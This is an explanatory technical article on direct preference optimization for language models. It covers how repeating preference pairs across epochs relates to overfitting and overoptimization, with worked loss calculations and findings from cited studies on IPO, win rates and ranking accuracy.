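# Repeating preference data and overfitting in direct preference optimization

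## What does it mean to repeat preference data in direct preference optimization?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a preference pair, holds a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred (the chosen answer) and one that the judge rejected. Training raises the model's probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which first fits a separate reward model to people's judgements and then trains the language model to score well under it. DPO became popular for training open models in late 2023. It is no longer the usual way to train the very best models, but Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, lists Olmo 3, SmolLM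 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as 2025 models whose recipes include DPO or a close variant.

Preference pairs cost money to collect, and developers often train on the same set more than once. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for a common open-source tool for direct preference optimization, lists three passes as the default, so a user who changes no settings trains on every pair three times.

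### One pair and its loss

In the documentation's toy pair, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are paragraphs long. UltraFeedback, a dataset behind many DPO models, has about 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four language models and ratings by GPT-4. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) turned these into pairs by taking the top-rated answer to each prompt as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected.

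For a prompt x with chosen answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_w) - \hat r(y_l)\bigr), \qquad \hat r(y) = \beta\,\bigl(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. Here π_θ is the model in training, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability it gives to the whole answer y, token by token. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of the starting model, usually one that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

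The implicit reward of an answer, r̂(y), is beta (β) times the difference between the answer's log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. It is positive when training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start. The margin is the chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's, and the loss depends only on this margin.

Suppose the reference model gives "blue" a log-probability of −2.0 and "green" −3.0. The model being trained starts out identical to the reference model, so the margin is 0 and the loss is 0.693. After some training, its log-probabilities are −1.5 and −5.0. With beta at 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.05 and −0.20, the margin is 0.25, and the loss is 0.576. Log-probabilities of −2.5 and −6.0 would have given the same margin, even though "blue" would be less likely than under the reference model. The loss shrinks as the margin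 grows but never reaches zero.

The formula comes out of RLHF's own objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus beta times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's output distribution has moved from the reference model's. For any reward function r, that problem has an exact solution:

$$\log \pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} + \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - \log Z(x)$$

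where π* is the best possible model and Z(x) makes its probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives β log(π*/π_ref) plus β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, sets the probability that one answer beats another at σ of the difference between their rewards. Both answers share a prompt, so Z(x) cancels in the difference. What remains is the expression inside the loss, and minimising it amounts to fitting the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood.

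DPO's loss has no separate KL penalty and keeps the KL constraint only through beta, which multiplies the gap between the two log-ratios to give the margin. A margin of 2 requires a gap of 20 when beta is 0.1, but only 4 when beta is 0.5, so a larger beta lets the model fit the pairs while moving less from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 for most experiments and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts.

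### Epochs, batches and updates

An epoch is one full pass over the training pairs. The pairs go through in batches, and each batch produces one update, a single change to the model's weights. Hence

$$\text{updates} = \frac{\text{pairs} \times \text{epochs}}{\text{batch size}}$$

The Zephyr run used roughly 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 32, which gives about 2,000 updates per epoch and 6,000 over three epochs. With a batch size of 64, the default in the original DPO experiments, three epochs would take about 3,000 updates. Batch size here means the total across all processors. Hugging Face's default of 8 is per device, so using it in the formula for a run on sixteen devices would overstate the number of updates by a factor of sixteen.

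Two checkpoints trained once on the same preference pairs can also differ if their runs were scheduled for different numbers of epochs. Tunstall and colleagues raised the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, over the first tenth of training and then lowered it linearly. If the rate ends at zero, a three-epoch run finishes its first epoch at about three quarters of the peak rate, whereas a one-epoch run finishes at zero.

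The second epoch of DPO reuses the prompts, answer pairs, and preference labels from the first. The reference model's probabilities for the answers also stay the same, so developers can compute them once and store them. Only the model being trained has changed. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model writes a new answer when it revisits a prompt, and that answer gets a new score.

### Three things that all go by the name of more data

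Adding data to a DPO run can mean showing the same pair again, making a new pair on an old prompt, or adding a pair on a new prompt. The update formula cannot distinguish them. Take a starting set of 25,000 pairs on 25,000 prompts, a batch size of 64, and a budget six times as large as one epoch:

| What fills the budget | Distinct prompts | Distinct pairs | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
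| The same pairs again | 25,000 | 25,000 | 6 | about 2,344 |
| New pairs on the old prompts | 25,000 | 150,000 | 1 | about 2,344 |
| Pairs on new prompts | 150,000 | 150,000 | 1 | about 2,344 |

The middle row follows the dataset that Rafailov and colleagues built for an experiment with film reviews. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. That makes 150,000 pairs but only 100,000 continuations, each of which appears in three pairs. Continuations therefore repeat within a single epoch, which a count of pairs doesn't show. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) gave each prompt five answers ranging in quality from best to worst, enough for ten pairs if every combination were used.

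*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a small model was trained to write sonnets. One version had 65 pairs on prompts that SFT had not used. Another had 325 pairs, also on 65 prompts, with slightly different rejected continuations. The 65-pair version beat its SFT starting point by 0.28 on chrF, a score of character overlap with a reference text, while the 325-pair version did not beat its own. The differences are too small and the data too limited to settle anything about DPO in general, but they show that using five times as many pairs does not necessarily improve the result.

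A prompt that is new in DPO may still be one the model saw earlier in training. A third version of the sonnet experiment used preference pairs built from the same poems as SFT, so DPO mostly repeated material the model had already seen. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* excluded every prompt that had appeared in SFT, which better isolates the effect of new prompts.

### What a training run records

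During training, the Hugging Face tool logs the loss, the average log-probability of the chosen and rejected answers, their implicit rewards, the margin, and the reward accuracy, which is the share of pairs with a positive margin. The tool computes all of these by scoring texts already in the dataset. The model doesn't have to write any answers, so the log contains no measure of how good its answers are.

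The meaning of reward accuracy also changes after the first epoch. During that epoch, the tool scores each batch before the model has trained on it, so the accuracy reflects performance on unfamiliar pairs. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on the pairs being scored, and a jump at the epoch boundary may reflect only that prior exposure. Computing the same metrics on held-out pairs avoids this problem. The tool can do this, but it runs no evaluation by default.

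Held-out pairs also have to be properly separate from the training pairs. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of human preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, trained a model with DPO for five epochs on 23,530 rows, including copies that showed the two versions in reverse order. It split the data into training and test sets by original question before making any copies. If it had split the data afterwards, near-duplicates of training rows could have ended up in the test set, and memorisation could have been mistaken for generalisation.

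### Outside measures of answer quality

To find out whether the answers improved, someone has to generate them and judge them. The usual measure is the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. The judge is generally another language model, because people are slow and expensive. Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on summaries from a DPO model and a model trained by reinforcement learning. People preferred the DPO summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when its instructions asked only for the better summary, and 54% when they also asked for concision, so the wording of the instructions alone changed which model won.

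*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, spread evenly over eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Usually, GPT-4 grades every answer from 1 to 10 and the score is the mean. GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as two people agreed with each other. But on pairs of deliberately similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. When answers were padded by restating a list in other words, GPT-4 wrongly preferred the padded version in 8.7% of cases, and two weaker judges did so in 91.3%.

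AlpacaEval tests a model on 805 instructions and reports its win rate against a baseline model. The baseline has changed, so Zephyr's 90.6%, measured against the older OpenAI model text-davinci-003, cannot be compared with later scores against GPT-4 Turbo. A larger problem is that the win rate depends heavily on the length of the answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), the same GPT-4 model scored 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The paper corrects for this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. It then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. The correction narrowed that model's range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site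 where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Task benchmarks don't rely on a judge of style. ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests of science, common sense, general knowledge and resistance to popular falsehoods, while coding benchmarks check programs. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared five DPO datasets using averages over such leaderboards, along with coding tasks. These scores help detect damage to a model's abilities, but they measure conversational quality poorly. The best checkpoint on task benchmarks may also differ from the one chat judges prefer. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team released a checkpoint with better maths, coding and reasoning scores over others that did better with chat judges, and warns that gains on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench do not bring proportional gains in real use.

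### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting means fitting the training pairs better than held-out pairs, measured as a gap in loss or accuracy between the two sets. After one epoch of DPO, for example, Zephyr's accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect and well above its accuracy on the test pairs, but this did not lower its chat scores.

Overoptimization is a fall in the quality of generated answers while the training objective still improves. In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes overfitting as a gap between performance on training and held-out data for the same task, and overoptimization as a gap between the measure that training improves and the goal that measure stands for. A model that learns to write long, confident answers because the preferred ones tended to be long and confident may do well on held-out pairs too and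 still be less useful, so testing it on more pairs of the same sort would not expose the problem.

Overfitting and overoptimization are not entirely separate. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, treat overfitting as the form that overoptimization takes in supervised learning, and DPO looks much like supervised learning because it has no separate reward model to exploit. Their experiments are still the best reason to distinguish the two terms. In DPO runs with only a weak constraint to stay close to the reference model, the win rate peaked a quarter of the way through the first epoch and then declined, before training had repeated any pair.

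## Why does the training loss keep pushing on pairs the model has already learned?

The next DPO update on a pair will still widen the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, however far apart the model already ranks them. The gradient of the loss sets the direction and size of each update.

### A weight that never reaches zero

Write m for a pair's margin. The loss is −log σ(m), and its derivative with respect to m is −(1 − σ(m)), which equals −σ(−m). The margin is beta times the log-ratio gap, meaning the amount by which training has raised the chosen answer's log-probability relative to the rejected one's. Since the reference model is frozen, its terms drop out of the derivative with respect to the weights θ, and the chain rule gives

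$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the direction that makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the pair's weight. With beta at 0.1 it falls as follows:

| Log-ratio gap | Margin | Weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
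| 10 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.313 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 50 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Small changes per token can produce a gap of 50. If both answers are 250 tokens long, the log-probability only has to rise by an average of 0.1 per token in one answer and fall by the same amount in the other.

The weight helps keep the model from degenerating into repetitive text. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the log-probability of chosen answers and lowering that of rejected ones without the weight. The resulting model's summaries of Reddit posts were little more than the word "when" repeated over and over.

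For one pair trained alone by plain gradient descent in small steps, the time needed to reach margin m is roughly proportional to m + eᵐ − 1. A margin of 3 takes about 8 times as long as a margin of 1, and a margin of 5 takes about 56 times as long. The margin never stops growing, but its growth slows until it is roughly logarithmic in time. In practice the slowdown is milder because RMSprop, used in the original DPO experiments, and Adam, another common optimiser, divide each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. If the gradient weights of all pairs shrink together, this division cancels much of the shrinkage.

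The weight then matters mostly relative to the weights of other pairs in the same batch. A pair with a gap of 50 has about 1/75 the weight of a pair with a gap of 0, while a pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88. Later epochs therefore give more weight to pairs the model still ranks wrongly. Some of these are hard pairs worth learning, and others are mislabelled.

### One label looks like unanimity

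Whether this endless push does harm depends on how much people agree about the pair. Suppose that 70% of annotators would prefer the first answer. The expected loss at margin m is then −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m), and its derivative is σ(m) − 0.7. The loss is lowest when σ(m) = 0.7, which gives a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. That corresponds to a log-ratio gap of about 8.5 with beta at 0.1, or about 1.7 with beta at 0.5. Past that point, the labels of the 30% who disagree pull the margin back down. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that, in general, the margin that minimises the expected loss is the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when agreement is 100%.

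Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, based their criticism of DPO on that last case, where everyone prefers one answer. The loss is then lowest when the other answer has a probability of zero, whatever the value of beta. Beta only sets how large a gap produces a given margin, and an infinite margin needs an infinite gap for any beta. The constraint that should keep the model near the reference model therefore weakens as the labels become more one-sided.

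Small samples of preferences are often unanimous even though real preferences rarely are. Azar and colleagues point out that when the true preference is 80%, a few labels can easily make it look like 100%. Three independent annotators would all choose the favoured answer about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). Most preference datasets have just one label per pair, which is unanimous by definition. With a true preference of 80%, that label favours the wrong answer one time in five, and the loss then pushes towards an infinite gap in the wrong direction.

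Reinforcement learning from a separate reward model has the same flaw in theory, since fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite rewards. Azar and colleagues argue that in practice developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, so the rewards stay finite. The second stage of training can then balance those rewards against the KL penalty. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so early stopping is one of the few ways to limit how closely the model fits the preference data.

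### The same label again

Repeating the data doesn't correct a one-sided sample. If only one annotator labeled a pair and chose the first answer, three epochs turn a count of 1 out of 1 into 3 out of 3, and the estimated preference is still 100%. Asking two more annotators could make the count 2 out of 3, and a finite margin would then minimize the loss.

A new pair helps less directly. Suppose annotators compared a concise answer with a padded one in each of ten pairs and chose the concise answer in seven. If a model responds to concision in general and cannot otherwise tell the pairs apart, its best margin is finite, just as it would be if ten people had judged one pair and split seven to three. Each new pair adds evidence about how often annotators prefer concision. But a model that can memorise all ten pairs can fit every label perfectly, including the three that go against the trend,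 so the labels no longer average out.

In the first epoch, the pairs are new to the model, so each update on average lowers the loss on the whole population they were drawn from. From the second epoch on, updates lower the loss on this particular set of pairs, and the model can learn the set's chance features along with its real patterns.

Wills and colleagues distinguish three sources of error that remain even when training exactly minimizes the loss on the available pairs. The first is the network's limited capacity, the second is the finite number of pairs, and the third is DPO's assumption that each answer has a single score. If 70% of people prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, the scores that fit those two comparisons imply that about 84% prefer A to C. If the true figure is 75%, no set of scores fits all three comparisons, however large the model. An extra epoch removes none of these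 errors, because it can only bring the model closer to the minimum on the same pairs.

They also prove that a low loss guarantees good preference accuracy, but the guarantee applies to the loss on the whole population, and it is loose. A loss 0.02 above the best possible still allows accuracy to fall as much as 20 percentage points short of its maximum. They caution that even high accuracy doesn't establish that the model's own answers have improved.

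### A loss with a finite target

Azar and colleagues' remedy is identity preference optimization (IPO). They first show that, when the Bradley-Terry model holds, RLHF and DPO both maximise the average log-odds that an answer beats a comparison answer, minus a KL penalty. Log-odds stretch without limit near certainty. Raising a win probability from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the objective, while raising one from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31. IPO uses the probability itself:

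$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[p(y \succ y')\bigr] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here y comes from the model in training, y′ comes from the source of the dataset's answers, and τ corresponds to beta. The exact solution has the same form as in RLHF, with an answer's average win probability in place of its reward. The log-ratio gap h between two answers is therefore the difference between their average win probabilities, divided by τ. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so h cannot exceed 1/τ.

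The true win probabilities are unknown, but Azar and colleagues prove that recorded labels can replace them in a squared-error loss without changing the solution. Each pair enters twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/τ when the first answer won and 0 when it lost. Swapping the order only changes the sign of h, so the two terms combine:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(h - \tfrac1\tau)^2 + h^2\bigr] = \bigl(h - \tfrac{1}{2\tau}\bigr)^2 + \text{constant}$$

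With τ at 0.1, the target gap is 5. The loss widens the gap until it reaches that target. Above 5 the gradient changes sign, so another pass over the pair narrows the gap. At a gap of 5, DPO with beta at 0.1 would still give the pair a weight of 0.38, about three quarters of its starting value.

The two losses can be compared on a single pair that the model fits in isolation, with beta and τ both at 0.1:

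| Share of labels for the first answer | Best gap under DPO | Best gap under IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 8.5 | 2 |
| 90% | 22 | 4 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 |
| 100% | infinite | 5 |

IPO limits the size of the error that a single noisy label can cause, and the developer can set that limit, but IPO doesn't remove the noise. If 70% of people prefer the same response in a pair, the gap should be 2, yet one label sets the target at 5, or at −5 if the annotator was in the minority. Repeating the pair trains the model toward the same wrong target again.

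IPO's finite target can leave the model favoring the rejected answer. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) describes IPO as a regression whose target is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant. If the reference model gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the chosen answer's, and the constant is 5, a perfect fit still leaves the rejected answer ahead by 15. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) also notes that IPO constrains only the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so it doesn't keep either probability near the reference model's.

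### From three parameters to a language model

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on a policy with three possible answers, no prompt and three adjustable parameters. The dataset recorded a preferred to b, b to c, and a to c, once each. They trained for 18,000 updates, each on nine randomly drawn pairs, at a learning rate of 0.01. Under DPO, the probability of a went to 1 at every value of τ they tried. Under IPO, the policy stayed close to the reference when τ was large.

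The experiment confirms the mathematics, but its conditions were very different from ordinary DPO training. Each of the three pairs came up about 54,000 times, compared with three times in a three-epoch run. The learning rate was also 10,000 times the 10⁻⁶ that Rafailov and colleagues used for language models. Comparing learning rates exaggerates the difference, because one small update to billions of weights can considerably change the probability of a long answer. Even so, a few thousand updates at a low learning rate leave most margins well short of their limit.

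The toy policy could also satisfy all three preferences at once. In a language model, all pairs share the same weights, so a change that widens one margin may narrow another. This makes it harder to fit every label separately, which weakens the argument from infinite gaps but doesn't refute it, because large models have plenty of room to memorise. Zephyr's near-perfect accuracy on its training pairs after one epoch suggests that a 7-billion-parameter model can fit most individual labels quickly, though reward accuracy counts a margin of 0.1 the same as a margin of 10.

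We therefore know from this argument where unlimited training would end, but not how far two or three epochs go in that direction. Rafailov and colleagues found in their 2024 experiments that IPO was less prone to overoptimization than DPO, as the argument would lead us to expect.

### What one gradient step does

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied how the model changes during training rather than where it ends up. For each answer, they compare the share of its recorded comparisons that it won with the share that the current model's margins predict it should win. They prove that a gradient step raises the answer's probability when the recorded share is higher, lowers it when the predicted share is higher, and leaves it unchanged when the two are equal. The change in log-probability is proportional to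 the difference between the two shares.

For an answer that appears in only one pair and won, the recorded share of wins is 1 and the predicted share is σ(m), where m is the margin. The difference, 1 − σ(m), equals the weight σ(−m) in the DPO gradient. This weight is positive for every finite margin, so each further pass over the pair should raise the chosen answer's probability and lower the rejected one's. If the labels were mixed, the updates could stop once the model's prediction matched the recorded share.

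The theorem does not account for how updating one answer affects others. When Kim and colleagues took one step on a single pair, the chosen answer became more likely and the rejected one less likely, as predicted, but an answer similar in meaning to the chosen one also became noticeably more likely. When they took a step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen answers became less likely. Kim and colleagues attribute this to interference between related answers, which means the theorem reliably predicts a pair's own contribution but is a poor guide to the combined result.

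### Answers that no pair contains

Noisy labels can't explain all of DPO's overoptimization, since quality can fall during the first epoch. Another cause is that the loss covers only the answers in the dataset. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) rewrite DPO as a logistic regression with one row per pair. Each row has +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for every other possible answer. There are far more possible answers than rows, so many different models can reach the same minimum.

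Their smallest example has three possible answers and two conflicting labels. One label prefers the first answer to the second, and the other prefers the second to the first. A model that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimises the loss, but so does one that puts almost all of it on the third answer, for which there is no evidence. A second epoch only repeats rows already in the regression, so it rules out none of these solutions, whereas a pair with a new answer adds a constraint.

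IPO has this limitation too. The same researchers also trained a small recurrent network on one preference between two short sequences. DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all moved substantial probability to sequences outside the pair.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that this lack of coverage is the central cause of overoptimization. They say it also distinguishes overoptimization from ordinary overfitting, because the dataset gives no direct way to evaluate answers it doesn't cover. They measure coverage with a coefficient, which is the average, over a model's own answers, of how many times more likely each answer is under that model than under the reference model. A model that always gives the same answer, with a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, has a coefficient of 1,000. If a method is robust to overoptimization, the amount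 of data it needs should depend on the coefficient of the good model it is trying to match. For DPO, the known guarantees depend on the largest coefficient of any model it could end up with, which may be extremely high.

To fix this, Huang and colleagues change one line of DPO. DPO uses log z, where z is the ratio of an answer's probability to its probability under the reference model. The new method uses z + log z, which makes large increases in probability count for much more. Suppose the rejected answer stays at its reference probability and the margin has to reach 5 with beta at 0.1. DPO must make the chosen answer e⁵⁰ times as likely, while the new method must make it about 47 times as likely. Huang and colleagues prove that their method has the better kind of guarantee. They also show that adding an ordinary SFT term to the DPO loss, a common fix, does not provide this guarantee in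 general.

The proof assumes that the dataset's answers came from the reference model, but UltraFeedback's answers came from other models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption with a method called PEPO. PEPO divides the pairs into separate subsets and trains a small DPO-style add-on to the model on each subset. To generate text, it puts the add-ons' probabilities on a common scale and scores each candidate answer by the lowest one. An accident in one subset's labels then has little influence unless the other subsets share it. PEPO generates text more slowly, and each add-on trains on fewer pairs, so using too many subsets makes the results worse.

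Barla and colleagues stress that there is no comparable proof for losses with a bounded target, such as IPO's, even where they help in practice. Their own proof restricts every margin to a fixed range from the start, so the gap cannot become infinite. It also covers only the tabular setting, in which the prompts and answers form finite lists and the policy can take any value for each entry. The error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible answers, which is so large for paragraphs of text that the bound is not useful in practice. In their May 2026 paper, it was still an open question whether a DPO-like method can have such a guarantee for general models when the source of the answers is unknown.

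## How soon does answer quality stop improving while the loss still falls?

In the best-documented experiments, from a 2024 study of overoptimization by Rafailov and colleagues, answer quality often peaked about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The study tracked win rates during DPO training. Its models were small and, as of late 2026, are old, but later work on newer models mostly supports its other main finding, that the loss is a poor guide to quality.

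### Sixty-three runs on Reddit summaries

Rafailov and colleagues trained models from Pythia, a family of open research models, to summarise Reddit posts. They used three sizes, with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and first gave each one SFT on the same summarisation data. They then trained on about 92,000 preference pairs for a single epoch, trying three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven values of beta for each size, or 63 combinations of size, loss and beta.

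The DPO loss keeps widening a pair's margin m, however large it already is. The IPO loss, which here takes the form (m − 1)², pulls the margin back if it exceeds 1. The SLiC loss is max(0, 1 − m), so it widens the margin only until it reaches 1. Under all three losses, a low beta lets the model move much further from the reference model.

To measure quality, the researchers had each model summarise 256 held-out posts and asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each summary with the human-written one in the dataset, showing the two in random order. They did this at four checkpoints during the epoch and again at its end, and recorded the KL divergence from the reference model each time.

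### Win rate against distance travelled

As the trained model's KL divergence from the reference model increased, the win rate of its summaries rose, then rose more slowly, and eventually fell. Under all three losses, beta largely determined how far from the reference model a run ended up.

Most of the loosely restrained runs did best about 25% of the way through the epoch, and their win rates then declined while the KL divergence kept rising. With a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates. The learning rate was still warming up for the first 150 updates, so these runs peaked only about 30 updates after warmup ended.

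No pair had come up twice by then, so repetition cannot have caused the decline, and memorisation is an unlikely cause too.

The 25% figure is approximate because, with so few checkpoints, the true peak could lie well to either side. A win rate from 256 comparisons has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small dip in any single run could be chance. The pattern is more convincing than any one run because it recurred across losses and model sizes, and the researchers found the same rise and fall when they trained a newer model, Gemma2-2b, on Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. But the 25% figure comes from one dataset at one learning rate, and there is no reason to expect the same fraction elsewhere.

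To describe the hump, Rafailov and colleagues borrowed a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had fitted to RLHF:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

In the RLHF work, R was the score from a trusted "gold" reward model, and a and b were constants that depended on the size of the reward model and its dataset. Rafailov and colleagues put GPT-4 win rates in place of the score. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d* = exp(a/b − 1), and the formula can then be rewritten as

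$$R(d) = b\,d\,\bigl(1 + \log(d^*/d)\bigr)$$

Under this formula, a model that has gone half the distance to the peak has 85% of the maximum gain. One that goes twice as far as the peak keeps only 61%, and at about 2.7 times the distance the gain is gone. The curve is quite flat near the peak, so stopping somewhat early sacrifices little of the gain.

The formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fitted about as well as the formula. The data therefore support the claim that win rate rises and then falls as d increases, but they don't establish this particular equation.

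### The effects of model size and loss

At the same settings, the 1B model ended at much higher KL divergences than the larger models, reached lower win rates and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization. This suggests, but only weakly, that still larger models would be more robust, because the comparison covers just three sizes from one family.

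IPO kept the model closer to the reference at a given beta, and the 6.9B model showed little or no overoptimization with it. DPO and SLiC gave similar results, although SLiC stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches 1 and DPO does not. This is some evidence against the idea that DPO overoptimizes mainly because it keeps increasing the margin. IPO is the only one of the three that reduces a margin that has overshot its target. That may be why it overoptimized less, but the study did not test this directly.

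Answer length doesn't fully explain the rise and fall in quality either. When the researchers added a length penalty to the DPO loss for the 2.8B model, the quality curve changed shape but still turned down.

### Loss and reward accuracy did not track win rate

A developer who never generates answers has to judge a run by its loss and reward accuracy. Rafailov and colleagues plotted both against win rate for their checkpoints and found little or no relationship for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship between accuracy and win rate, but only because larger models both fitted the preference pairs better and wrote better summaries. There was no such relationship among checkpoints of the same model size.

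This differs from pretraining, in which a lower loss on text generally goes with a more capable model.

Some of the missing correlation has more ordinary explanations. According to the study's experimental details, loss and accuracy were measured on the 256 held-out prompts, although the plot caption calls them training statistics. If the details are right, accuracy also has an error of about 3 points, and noise in both quantities would obscure a modest relationship. The plots also combine runs with different betas, whose losses are not on the same scale.

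### One set of rankings, many losses

Suppose a model ranks 75% of held-out pairs correctly, and every margin is either +1 or −1. A correct pair has a loss of 0.313 and a wrong one has a loss of 1.313, so the mean is 0.75 × 0.313 + 0.25 × 1.313, or about 0.56. If every margin triples, the loss falls to 0.049 on correct pairs and rises to 3.049 on wrong ones, which raises the mean to about 0.80. Reward accuracy stays at 75% because no margin has changed sign.

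The last column of the table below shows the same growth in margins on training pairs that the model has learned to rank perfectly:

| Size of every margin | Mean loss, 75% of pairs correct | Mean loss, all pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

The held-out loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.1, where the model's confidence matches its accuracy. From a margin of about 2.4 onwards, it is higher than the untrained model's loss. The training loss falls throughout. The rise in held-out loss would come entirely from overconfidence on pairs the model was already getting wrong, although the curves would look like textbook overfitting.

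Recomputing a finished model's loss with beta at 0.3 instead of 0.1 triples every margin and could raise the loss from 0.56 to 0.80, even though the model's answers stay the same. Held-out losses computed with different betas therefore can't be compared directly. Reward accuracy doesn't have this problem, because multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign.

### Models that still favour the rejected answer

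Another limitation of reward accuracy is that it depends only on how far training has moved the two answers' probabilities, not on where they started. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) uses a stricter measure, ranking accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one.

A pair can count towards reward accuracy even when the model is much more likely to produce the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −120 and the rejected answer −100, and training changes these to −115 and −105. The log-ratio gap is 10, which gives a reward margin of 1 when beta is 0.1, so the pair counts as correct. Yet the model is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the rejected answer as the chosen one.

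The paper proves exactly how low the loss has to go before the ranking is right. If the reference model favours the rejected answer by c in log-probability, the model ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L} \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

With beta at 0.1, the loss on that pair must fall to 0.127 to overturn the starting ranking if c is 20, and to 0.007 if c is 50. DPO's gradient shrinks as the loss falls, so even moderately bad starting rankings are very hard to overturn.

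The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogue data, with three random seeds each. In the Pythia runs, the loss fell steadily, but when validation loss was at its lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the margins on pairs already in the right order.

The finished models Zephyr, Tulu 2, Llama 2 Chat and Gemma did no better, with ranking accuracies below 60% on most of the common preference datasets tested. On one set of pairs with several human votes each, Zephyr scored 54% after an adjustment for length, whereas a model that perfectly optimized the DPO objective would have scored between 86% and 100%, depending on beta. On UltraFeedback, Zephyr put all four answers to a prompt in the right order 3.5% of the time, compared with about 4.2% for random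 guessing, despite its near-perfect reward accuracy on training pairs from that dataset.

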